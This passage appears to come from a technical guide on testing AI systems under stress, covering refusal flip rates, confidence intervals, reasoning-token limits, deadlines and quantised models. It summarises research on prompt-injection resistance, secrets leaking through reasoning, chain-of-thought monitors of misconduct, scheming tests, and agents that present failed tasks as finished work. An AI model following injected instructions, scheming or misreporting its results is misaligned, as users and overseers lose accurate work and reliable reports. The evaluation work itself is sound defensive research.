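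The conditional flip rate picks up changes that totals hide. If stress makes a system answer 20 requests it used to refuse and refuse 20 others it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same, but the conditional flip rate shows the change. The 20 new answers may be more dangerous than the 20 it stopped giving.

Both measures need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, to expose a system that refuses everything. *CausalT5k* (2026) reports a similar case in a test of causal reasoning, where the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of invalid claims but accepted only 40% of valid ones.

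Including harmless requests in the test also helps explain why a system refuses fewer harmful ones. If it refuses fewer harmless requests too, it has become more compliant in general. If it refuses more of them, it has become worse at telling the two kinds apart, and an instruction to be stricter is unlikely to help. The most informative harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8% of such requests with fewer experts, down from 24.0%, which would look like an improvement if they were the only requests tested.

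Ordinary questions with known answers are a useful third set. If stress changes those answers as often as it changes refusals, the model has probably become less stable in general, not just on safety.

### Example: 500 harmful requests

In a hypothetical test, a tester sends the same 500 harmful requests to a system twice, first without stress and then under stress. The system refuses 480 requests without stress and 456 under stress.

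| | Refused under stress | Complied under stress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused without stress** | 450 | 30 | 480 |
| **Complied without stress** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 456 | 44 | 500 |

The refusal rate falls 4.8 percentage points, from 96.0% to 91.2%. The number of harmful requests the system answers more than doubles, from 20 to 44, even though retention is 95% (456 ÷ 480). When a property starts near 100%, the number of failures is usually more informative than the success rate.

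The conditional flip rate is 30 ÷ 480, or 6.25%. A different sample of requests would have given a somewhat different figure, and the Wilson interval estimates the range of plausible values. With a rate p, a sample of n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.0625 and n = 480, the interval is (0.0665 ± 0.0220) ÷ 1.008, or about 4.4% to 8.8%. The simpler textbook formula works badly when a rate is close to zero, as flip rates often are.

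The tester can use McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the drop. The test uses only the 36 requests whose outcome changed, because the 464 with the same outcome in both runs contain no information about the direction of change. If the stress had no effect on refusals, each of the 36 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would be about 0.00007, or 1 in 14,000.

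Pairing the requests also makes the estimate of the drop more precise. The 95% interval for the 4.8-point drop is about 2.5 to 7.1 points. With two separate sets of 500 requests and the same refusal rates, the interval would have been about 1.8 to 7.8 points.

The significance test shows only that the stress changed the refusal rate. Whether the change is acceptable depends on the floor. The Wilson interval for the stressed refusal rate is 88.4% to 93.4%, so the system fails if its floor is 95% but passes, despite the drop, if its floor is 85%.

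A reader can reproduce most of these calculations with evalci, a free Python library that Chandrahas built for tables with one row per question. It switches to an approximate form of McNemar's test when more than about 25 cases have changed, so it would give a probability of about 0.00013 here, which leads to the same conclusion.

Testing several stress levels raises the chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. Holm's method is a common correction for the number of comparisons. Suppose four stress levels give p-values of 0.00007, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.40. The tester multiplies the smallest by 4, the next by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, which gives 0.00028, 0.045, 0.06 and 0.40. The third result is below the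 usual threshold of 0.05 before the correction but not after it.

The result of 0.40 doesn't prove that the mildest stress is harmless, since a test with too few requests can miss a real effect. Kadadekar, for instance, detected no overall effect from mixing different requests in one batch, but the test could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 points or more. To show that an effect is small, the tester first chooses the largest acceptable change. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose 3 points in either direction, and treated a change as equivalent to zero only if its whole 90% interval lay within that margin. Suppose that at the mildest level 14 requests changed to compliance and 9 changed to refusal. The refusal rate falls by 1 point, with a 90% interval from a rise of 0.6 to a fall of 2.6. The whole interval lies within a margin of 3 points, but not within one of 2.

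The sample should therefore be large enough to detect the smallest change that matters. If each condition gets a separate set of requests, the usual formula gives about 400 requests per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 91.2%, and about 1,900 for a fall from 96% to 94%. Using the same requests in both conditions normally reduces these numbers, by an amount that depends on how many outcomes change.

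### Checking the judge

A test with thousands of answers needs an automated judge, often another language model, to label each answer as a refusal or as compliance. When real changes between the two are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. Kadadekar examined 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were genuine. Many of the others were the same refusal in different words. Counting only the genuine changes cut the estimated rate of change to about 0.16% of all cases.

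Larger effects can also shrink when people relabel the answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had two people label 587 answers without knowing which condition had produced them. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the 18.4-point rise in harmful answers fell to 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers, and to 17.0 when they also counted partial help. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the automated judge had found a 6.6-point rise, but clearly harmful answers rose by only 2.5 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as harmful, so the tester should decide whether partial help counts as compliance before the runs begin.

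In the example, people should read all 36 pairs of answers that changed. If 8 of the 30 apparent switches to compliance turned out to be refusals, the conditional flip rate would fall to 22 ÷ 480, or 4.6%. The split would be 22 to 6, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004).

Reading only the changed cases biases the count, because it can remove false flips but can't find missed ones. The tester should also read a random sample of the unchanged cases. If 2 of 100 cases sampled from the 450 labeled as refusals in both conditions were actually compliance under stress, that would suggest about 9 missed flips among the 450.

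### What zero failures can show

Suppose a system gets through 300 stressed trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives the same answer.

Three hundred clean trials are much weaker evidence against lower failure rates. A system that fails once in 200 trials on average would still pass all 300 trials 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would pass 74% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials, while ruling out 0.1% takes about ten times as many. So 300 clean trials can't exclude a failure rate of 0.5%, which would mean 500 failures a month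 in a system that handles 100,000 relevant requests a month.

Kaur's calculation also assumes that the trials are roughly independent and resemble real use. Thirty requests, each worded ten ways, are not 300 independent trials. If the judge misses one failure in five, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the 300 trials are split evenly across six stress levels, each level has only 50, and its upper limit is about 6%.

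Running more trials is one remedy, but more informative trials can reduce the number needed. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt at such an attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence about whether a system is safe, however high its success rate. Stress tests therefore benefit from requests that the system reliably refuses without stress but would probably answer when weakened.

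### Common mistakes

Ordinary variation between runs is easy to mistake for an effect of the fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so if an agent's end state matches its clean run in 60% of faulty trials, the fault may have had almost no effect.

The conditional flip rate is especially prone to distortion from random variation, because it can't go below zero and random changes always push it up. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran the unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE with the same requests in a different order. Nine of about 252 initially safe answers turned harmful, a flip rate of roughly 3.6% with no stress, and 11 answers went the other way. With fewer experts the flip rate was about 40%, far too much for this variation to explain. The 6.25% in the 500-request example is less clear-cut. The tester should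 run the fault-free condition twice and report the flip rate between those two runs alongside the rate under the fault. McNemar's test is less vulnerable, since random changes tend to go equally in both directions.

Runs in which no fault fired also shouldn't count as evidence that the system coped. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 12.2% of the runs meant to contain faults received none, and leaving them out raised the average drop in task scores from 60% to 67%. But leaving them out can introduce some bias, because in many of them the agent had never called a tool, so they differed from the rest before any fault could occur. It is safest to report both figures and to compare the remaining runs only with fault-free runs of the same tasks.

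An average across models may not describe any of them. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested seven models with about two thirds to three quarters of their usual experts. Under the jailbreak, harmful answers rose by 18.4, 9.5 and 6.6 points on three models, fell by 5.3 and 4.2 on two, and hardly changed on the other two. The average is a rise of 3.6 points, which is far too low for the first model and in the wrong direction for two others. Kadadekar found a similar pattern across 15 models. Larger batches turned 159 answers into refusals and 81 into compliance, a net shift toward refusal, but the rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39% between models, so the total may not apply to the one an operator runs. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports comparisons of quality and safety whose direction also differed from model to model. A report should give each model's results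 first, and an average only if those results broadly agree.

The last mistake is to score an honest report of failure as a plain failure. An agent that reports it couldn't reach the map service and offers another way to find the address has degraded gracefully. Iannillo and colleagues describe a case much like this, which their automated judge scored at zero. The judge gave nearly full marks for fulfilling the task to an agent that answered from memory without calling its tool.

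Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks during an outage. The first reports 38 of its 40 failures, and the second reports 5 and presents the other 35 as finished work. Both get the same completion score, but the second agent's users will act on 35 wrong results. Testers should separately record whether the agent completed the task and whether it described the outcome correctly. They should record both in fault-free runs too, because otherwise an agent that always reports a problem would look perfectly honest. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the tool call had succeeded.

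## Testing with fewer reasoning tokens and tighter deadlines

Limiting reasoning tokens is the easiest stress to apply, because the tester only has to change a setting. But there are several ways to impose the limit, and they can produce very different results at the same number of tokens.

### Three ways to limit reasoning

With a hard cut-off, the reasoning and the answer usually share one limit, so a model still reasoning when it reaches the limit produces no answer.

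Forcing the model to answer limits only its reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this called budget forcing. When the reasoning reaches its budget, the software inserts a marker that ends it, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from what it has worked out so far. If the model tries to finish sooner, the software inserts "Wait," and the model continues reasoning. Because budget forcing can lengthen reasoning as well as shorten it, a tester can compare budgets knowing that the model actually used them.

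An effort setting doesn't cut the model off, so the model normally finishes and answers, but the tester can't fix the number of tokens. A label such as "high" also doesn't mean the same thing for every model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared agents at different effort levels using software that set "high" at 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models. OpenAI doesn't publish the budgets behind its levels.

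Suppose a question normally takes 700 tokens of reasoning and 100 for the answer, and the limit is 500. Under a hard cut-off, the user gets no answer, but the failure is explicit. With a forced answer, the model replies without the last 200 tokens of reasoning, and the reply may be a guess that looks like any other answer. At low effort, the model may finish its reasoning in 400 tokens, or it may use 600 and exceed the limit.

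A tester should use the same method as the deployed system, and log how many tokens the model actually used. Trying to suppress the reasoning may have no effect. In an experiment in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), five of seven reasoning models couldn't suppress theirs.

### When reasoning crowds out the answer

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how a hard cut-off affects accuracy. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. The model's reasoning can be switched off, so they could compare its accuracy with and without reasoning at the same limit.

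| Limit on all output tokens | Correct, answering directly | Correct, reasoning first | Reasoning finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.8% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |

At the 512-token limit, direct answers averaged 152 tokens and reasoning averaged 460. Reasoning caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it averaged 744 tokens and direct answers averaged 153. Nie and colleagues call the loss a coupling tax because the reasoning and the answer share one token budget.

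Even the 56.9% overstates the reasoning mode's accuracy. When the limit cut the model off, the scoring software searched the unfinished text for an answer and, if it found nothing better, took the last number. Without these recovery rules, accuracy at 512 tokens falls below 6%. A service that shows users only the final answer would be closer to the lower figure, so testers who use such rules should also report the score without them.

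A simple formula explains the pattern. Let F be the share of problems on which the reasoning finishes within the limit, C the accuracy on those problems, and T the accuracy on the problems where the limit cuts the reasoning off. Every problem falls into one of the two groups, so

accuracy = F × C + (1 − F) × T

At 512 tokens, F is 37.4%, C is 99.0% and T is 31.8%:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%

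This necessarily matches the measured accuracy, because all three inputs come from the same problems. When Nie and colleagues instead estimated the inputs from random samples of 50 problems, the formula predicted accuracy across budgets with an average error of about 3.5 percentage points. A tester can therefore run about 50 tasks with a generous limit, record how long the reasoning takes on each, and estimate where accuracy will drop before running the full test.

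The formula also shows when reasoning becomes worthwhile. If D is the accuracy of direct answers, reasoning draws level when F × C + (1 − F) × T = D, which rearranges to

F = (D − T) ÷ (C − T)

With the figures for 512 tokens, F = (93.1 − 31.8) ÷ (99.0 − 31.8) = 0.91. About 91% of the reasoning would have to finish in time, but only 37% did. This is a rough estimate because C and T change with the limit. By the same formula, T was only about 17% at 256 tokens. C probably falls as the limit rises, since the problems that finish first tend to be easier.

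That also limits another of the paper's suggestions, treating reasoning that finishes in time as a sign that the answer is right. This worked 99% of the time for Qwen3-8B on school maths with 512 tokens. The tester would have to measure this rate again for harder tasks or higher limits.

The token limit at which reasoning starts to outperform direct answers varies by task. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, direct answers scored 68.4% and reasoning scored 54.8% at a limit of 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, reasoning scored 71.0% and direct answers scored 68.6%. On five sets of reasoning tasks outside mathematics, reasoning started to outperform direct answers at limits ranging from about 512 tokens to more than 2,048. An operator whose system does several kinds of work may need a different limit for each.

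Nie and colleagues also conclude that larger models lose more, but their other results suggest that generation matters more than size. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B got 95.5% of the school maths problems right when it answered directly but only 18.4% when it reasoned first, because just 0.7% of its reasoning finished within the limit. It lost 77 points, compared with 36 for Qwen3-8B, but it is also from a newer generation. Qwen3.5-9B, a third of the 27B model's size, lost about as much, at 78 points. Qwen3-32B, which is from the same generation as Qwen3-8B but four times the size, lost 38 points on a sample of 120 problems. The newer models may reason for longer. If so, an operator who upgrades to a better model and keeps the old token limit could end up with a worse service.

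### Giving the answer its own budget

The obvious remedy is to reserve some tokens for the answer. In the version Nie and colleagues tested, the model first tries to answer directly. If it doesn't finish within a small limit, it starts again with reasoning. If the reasoning also runs out of tokens, the software gives the unfinished text to the same model with reasoning switched off and a separate token allowance for the answer.

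They compared this with the same sequence of steps under a shared limit. On 106 hard problems from MATH-500, none of the reasoning finished within 1,024 tokens, and the separate allowance raised accuracy from 10.4% to 35.8%. On all 500 problems, with 2,048 tokens for reasoning, it raised accuracy from 55.0% to 67.2%. With 4,096 tokens, more of the reasoning finished by itself, so the gain was smaller, from 71.8% to 74.0%. Of the 284 problems that the first direct attempt hadn't settled, the reasoning finished on 25 with the smaller budget and 127 with the larger one. A bigger answer allowance and a second try raised accuracy to 78.8%.

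The separate allowance uses extra tokens because the model must read its unfinished reasoning again. Counting those tokens raises the best version's average from 2,645 to 3,931 per problem. With 2,048 tokens, the split method also scored slightly below direct answers (67.2% against 68.4%). On school maths, it never beat direct answers with a 512-token limit, which got 93.1% right using 152 tokens. The split version that used the fewest tokens got 91.4% right using 204. Switching reasoning off may be the best degraded mode when tasks are easy and tokens are scarce.

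In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) adapt Qwen2.5-7B for phones, which are always short of memory and power. They add a small set of weights that make the model reason, train those weights to keep the reasoning short, and use a small classifier to turn them on only for questions that need them. Turning them off can affect accuracy as well as speed. In one version, before the training to shorten reasoning, the added weights raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 56% but lowered it on a set of short programming tasks from 83% to 60%.

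A system that calls its model several times also needs a limit on the total number of tokens it uses. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) enforces this limit by checking the worst case before each call. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens and the system has used 2,700. Another attempt would need a 300-token prompt and could produce up to 1,024 tokens, which could bring the total to 4,024. The system doesn't make the call, and instead returns the most common answer from its earlier attempts. If no attempt has produced a readable answer, it returns no answer, which is an explicit failure.

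With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, this system averaged 60.5% across four tests using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 58.6% to 59.1% for three other methods under the same cap. The gain is small, and part of it comes from using leftover tokens to compare candidate answers. The guarantee probably matters more to an operator than the extra accuracy, but to keep it, the system sometimes leaves more than 1,000 tokens unused.

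### Turning deadlines into tokens

Users experience a deadline in seconds, but the model spends tokens. For a single call, the conversion is

tokens available = (deadline − wait for the first token) × tokens per second

With a deadline of 10 seconds, a wait of 1 second and a speed of 60 tokens per second, the model can write 9 × 60 = 540 tokens. If the server gets busy and the speed drops to 30, it can write 270.

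Those two figures are close to the 512 and 256 tokens in the school maths test. If Qwen3-8B behaved as it did there, the arrival of other customers would cut its accuracy with reasoning from 56.9% to 18.0%, a retention of 32%, even with the same model and questions. Its accuracy with direct answers would fall only from 93.1% to 87.5%, a retention of 94%.

This assumes that the software lowers the token limit when the server slows down. If the limit stays at 540, a full-length response takes 1 + 18 = 19 seconds and misses the deadline. A tester should try both a lowered and a fixed limit, and count late, cut-off and wrong answers separately because each needs a different fix. The wait for the first token also usually grows under load. If it rises to 3 seconds, there is time for only 210 tokens instead of 270.

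A time limit that looks generous for a chatbot can be very tight for an agent, because an agent calls the model repeatedly. Suppose the shoe shop's agent has 30 seconds to reply and makes three model calls, each with a 1-second wait, plus two database lookups of 2 seconds each. That leaves 23 seconds for writing, or 1,380 tokens at 60 tokens per second, which is 460 per call. If the model writes at half the speed and each wait is 3 seconds, the agent has 17 seconds for writing, or 510 tokens, which is 170 per call.

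The operator should base the token limit on the speed measured at peak load on the equipment that will run the system. Timings from published benchmarks are a poor substitute. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their timings may not reflect real use, because they ran many agents in parallel and sometimes hit the providers' rate limits.

The main comparison is easiest to run with token limits, since they don't depend on how busy the server is. A smaller set of runs against a real clock can confirm that the conversion from seconds to tokens holds. The operator can also use the results to define a degraded mode in advance. If reasoning on a task only helps above 1,500 tokens, the system can switch to direct answers whenever the current speed leaves time for fewer. It can also switch to a smaller, faster model, though that has its own risks.

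A token limit also does not account for changes that happen while the model reasons. In the shoe shop, another customer may buy the last pair in size 42 while the agent is working out whether an exchange is allowed. To test for this, the tester can script a change at a fixed time, such as 5 seconds after the request, and compare the results with runs in which nothing changes. The score should depend on whether the action was right when it took effect. More reasoning can then lower the score, and an agent that checks the stock again just before acting should do better than one that relies on what it read at the start. Time pressure may also lead an agent to break rules, which requires a different kind of test.

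### What happens to safety

Cutting the reasoning budget weakens some safety properties much more than others. Wu and colleagues gave 12 open models budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens and forced them to answer. They measured how well the models resisted prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page), how well they protected a secret in their instructions, and how often they refused harmful requests.

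Resistance to prompt injection generally rose with the reasoning budget. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Its success at keeping secrets rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed, with Qwen3-8B's staying around 70% at every budget.

In a shortage, these curves apply in reverse. Cutting QwQ-32B from 16,000 tokens to 100 would leave it with about 47% of its resistance to injection and 75% of its ability to keep secrets, while a model like Qwen3-8B would keep almost all of its refusals. A tester who measured only refusals would conclude that the cut was harmless. Wu and colleagues didn't report usefulness at the same budgets, so their results don't show whether resistance to injection falls faster than the quality of ordinary work.

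They attribute the gains to the prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to identify and apply such a rule. Without the rule, a bigger reasoning budget might help less. The refusal rate may also have stayed flat because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so a tester should calculate the conditional flip rate too.

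An operator who reduces an agent's reasoning should also reduce its exposure to attacks. When the shoe shop's agent switches to shorter reasoning, it could stop opening attachments and links from customers, since injected instructions would arrive through them. The lower refund limit in that mode would reduce the damage from any that got through.

Wu and colleagues were responding to a January 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, which found that more reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to several kinds of attack. According to Wu and colleagues, that study also found little benefit for harmful requests. The two studies therefore agree on the main pattern, across large commercial models and small open ones. Wu and colleagues object that Zaremba's team said little about how they increased the computation and assumed that attackers can't see the reasoning.

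When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer, the trend reversed. The share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the injected instruction fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to under 20% with 16,000. Longer reasoning gives unsafe text more chances to appear. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token would be about 1% over 100 tokens (1 − 0.9999^100) and about 80% over 16,000. The actual risk varies from token to token, but the total still grows with length.

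How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker wants a secret, the attack succeeds once the secret appears in visible reasoning, even if the final answer is a refusal. If the attacker wants the model to follow an injected instruction, a mention of it in the reasoning may do no harm, unless the model can call tools while it reasons and acts on the instruction before it answers. In systems that show users the reasoning, a shorter reasoning budget may therefore protect secrets better but make the final answers easier to manipulate.

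Effort settings can also affect refusals when a request is difficult to judge. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b on harmful requests that were hard to recognise. With short inputs, the model responded safely to 72%, 91% and 92% of them at low, medium and high effort. With very long inputs, the rates were 12%, 40% and 63%. The low-effort rate was therefore 79% of the medium-effort rate with short inputs, but only 30% of it with very long ones. A test using only short, plainly worded requests would probably miss most of that drop.

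Less reasoning also leaves less evidence for anyone supervising the model. Some developers use a second model to read the first one's reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), this monitoring generally works better when the reasoning is longer, and a monitor that can read the reasoning does much better than one that sees only actions and final answers. In two groups of tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5 Thinking, and its reasoning was much shorter. OpenAI attributes much of the drop in monitorability to flaws in the tests, so the result is weak evidence that shorter reasoning makes monitoring harder. An operator who lowers the effort setting should still measure the monitor's detection rate again, because misbehaviour can become harder to spot even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

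### When more reasoning makes things worse

More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy, so a tester can't assume the highest budget is the safest setting and look only for the point where cuts begin to hurt. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. They compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, agent design and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. The results show that extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve an agent, but they don't show that it usually reduces accuracy.

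The same runs suggest that a low-effort agent should keep verifying its results. On three of the benchmarks, agents that took explicit steps to verify, for example by writing a test for their own code, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and agents may verify more when a task is going well. But Anthropic warns that its small model is more likely to skip checks at the lowest effort, so a tester should count the checks at each effort level as well as the completed tasks.

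Reasoning can hurt safety too. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on and off. In one jailbreak scenario, both models did better with reasoning off. Opus 4 also did better without it in tests of scheming, in which a model could deceive people or pursue a hidden goal. Overall, reasoning models still tended to perform best. OpenAI cautions against sweeping conclusions because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. It also ran its internal tests with few adjustments, which may have caused small inconsistencies.

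*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* shows how much a safety comparison can depend on the measure. It compares reasoning models with non-reasoning relatives in five families, using harmful requests and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. A model's score is the share of harmful requests it refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, looks safer than GPT-4.1 Mini, which doesn't reason, if only harmful requests are counted, because it refused 96% of them and GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90%. But o4-mini also refused 49% of the harmless requests, so it scored 0.47, while GPT-4.1 Mini rarely refused those and scored 0.83.

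In four of the five families, the reasoning model scored no better than the non-reasoning one. The exception was DeepSeek R1, whose better score the paper attributes to its training. Most of the pairs differ in more than reasoning, and in one pair, one model has more than twice as many weights as the other. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3 235B that share a base model. The version without reasoning refused 6.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 15.3 points fewer of the harmless ones.

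These comparisons don't show that interrupting a reasoning model makes it safer. Developers train a non-reasoning version to answer directly, whereas an interrupted model has to answer from unfinished reasoning. Only two models in the suppression experiment stopped reasoning, and one kept its score while the other got worse. Testers should therefore treat "reasoning off" and "reasoning cut short" as separate conditions. They should also run the full set of safety tests at every effort level the system will use, because a score measured at high effort doesn't carry over to the low effort that customers get at busy times.

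### Stopping early with a known error rate

A fixed budget gives an easy question as many tokens as a hard one. Several methods instead stop the reasoning once the model's confidence score passes a threshold, which somebody has to choose. These scores rarely match real probabilities, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the answers are right. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator choose an acceptable error rate and calculates the threshold from it.

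Their method checks the model's confidence in a trial answer after each paragraph of reasoning. If the confidence passes an upper threshold, the software stops the reasoning and returns the answer. If it falls below a lower threshold, which rises as the model uses tokens, the software gives up on the question. Without the lower threshold, the model would use its whole token budget on questions it can't solve, so this rule saves the most tokens when such questions are common. Giving up is also useful in a degraded system, because the user can get "I couldn't work this out in time" instead of a guess.

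To set the upper threshold, the operator needs validation questions with known answers. The software tries many thresholds on them and calculates how often each would have led to a confident wrong answer. It adds a margin to each error rate to account for the small sample, discards every threshold whose adjusted rate is above the operator's target, and picks the remaining one that wastes the least reasoning.

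The margin matters a lot with small samples. Suppose the target is 5%, and at some threshold the model stops with a wrong answer on 3% of the validation questions. If that is 15 errors in 500, the operator can be 90% confident that the true rate is below about 4.2%, so the threshold passes. If it is 3 errors in 100, the upper limit is about 6.6%, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is the same.

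Wang and colleagues checked this on 1,011 mathematics competition problems with Qwen3-8B. They drew 40 random validation sets of 50 problems each and measured the errors on the rest. The error rate consistently stayed below the target with the margin, but many runs exceeded the target without it.

An operator could use the method to plan degraded modes, for instance by calculating one threshold for a 2% error rate in normal operation and another for a 5% rate at busy times.

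But the guarantee holds only if the validation questions resemble the ones the system will get. When the validation problems needed shorter reasoning than the test problems, the method controlled the lower threshold's errors less well, though it still controlled the upper threshold's fairly well. The method also assumes that errors change in only one direction as a threshold moves, which is difficult to verify with a small sample. And the bound applies to the average error across questions, so the system could stay under 5% overall while getting a rare and important type of question wrong most of the time.

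Wang and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and science, where answers are easy to mark. They note that current confidence signals don't work well for less structured tasks. The method also limits only wrong answers, not unsafe ones. In principle an operator could count harmful replies as errors, but would then need validation requests with reliable safety labels and a signal that tracks harm, since a model can be very confident in a harmful reply.

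The method doesn't guarantee that the system meets a deadline. If the model's confidence stays between the two thresholds, it reasons until it reaches its maximum budget. The operator still needs a forced answer or a refusal at that point. Errors in forced answers should be counted separately, because the error bound covers only confident early stops.

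## Testing compressed models

Quantisation makes a model's numbers less exact but, unlike a cut to the reasoning budget, doesn't make the model stop sooner. It is useful because one graphics processor can then serve more people at once, as the earlier memory calculation showed. The rounding is deliberate and repeatable, unlike a random hardware error, so a tester can measure its effects before anyone relies on the compressed model.

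### How one large number can erase small differences

Quantisation works like rounding to the nearest mark on a ruler. With b bits the ruler has 2^b marks, so 4 bits give 16 marks with 15 equal gaps between them. In the simplest version, the software stretches the ruler from the smallest number to the largest, which makes each gap

step = (largest − smallest) ÷ (2^b − 1)

Suppose the numbers are 0, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.9. At 4 bits the step is 0.9 ÷ 15 = 0.06, so 0.25 becomes 0.24 and the others stay the same. If a fifth number, 30, is put on the same scale, the step grows to 30 ÷ 15 = 2, and all four small numbers round to zero.

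| Original number | 4 bits, without the 30 | 4 bits, with the 30 | 6 bits, with the 30 | 8 bits, with the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 30 | – | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With 6 bits, 0.25 and 0.6 still become the same number. With 8 bits, all five are distinct again.

Language models contain a few such outliers among many small values. Using more bits helps, and so does using more than one scale. If the 30 has its own scale, the other four numbers keep their step of 0.06 even at 4 bits. Each extra scale takes up memory, so a common compromise is one scale for every 64 numbers.

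### Compressing the weights or the cache

A developer compresses a model's weights once, before deployment, and every request then uses the same smaller file of rounded weights. A tester can evaluate that file before release, and the results should hold until someone changes the file or the software that runs it.

Serving software can compress the KV cache while the model is answering. For each earlier token, the cache stores a "key", which the model uses to find relevant tokens, and a "value", which carries the token's content. The software rounds these keys and values, while the weights can stay at 16 bits. This is usually a setting, so an operator could turn it on at busy times without changing the model file. A safety test run with the setting off would not cover the model's behavior at those times.

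### Good quality scores, lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* tests whether a developer can approve a compressed model on its quality scores alone. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. Forty use GGUF formats, which are popular for running models on personal computers, and range from 16 bits per weight down to about 2. The other eleven use AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that store weights with 4 bits. Each combination got 735 ordinary prompts and 468 safety prompts.

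The study classes a combination as a hidden danger if its quality score is no more than 2 points below that of the uncompressed model while its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. A near-hidden danger may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine combinations met the first definition and one met the second, with refusal rates 11 to 68 points lower. These are six of the ten:

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
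|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The quality score here is BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. With a higher score, the compressed Llama would probably pass a quality check, but the score doesn't prove that the model became more capable.

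Three formats that all use 4 bits changed the refusal rate by very different amounts, so the number of bits doesn't explain these results. Judged by another language model, GGUF's Q4_K_M changed the rate by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, while AWQ and GPTQ each changed it by more than 50 points in at least one. The formats ran on different software, which may account for part of the gap, for instance if the programs laid out the prompts differently. A tester should therefore compare each compressed model with an uncompressed one on the same software.

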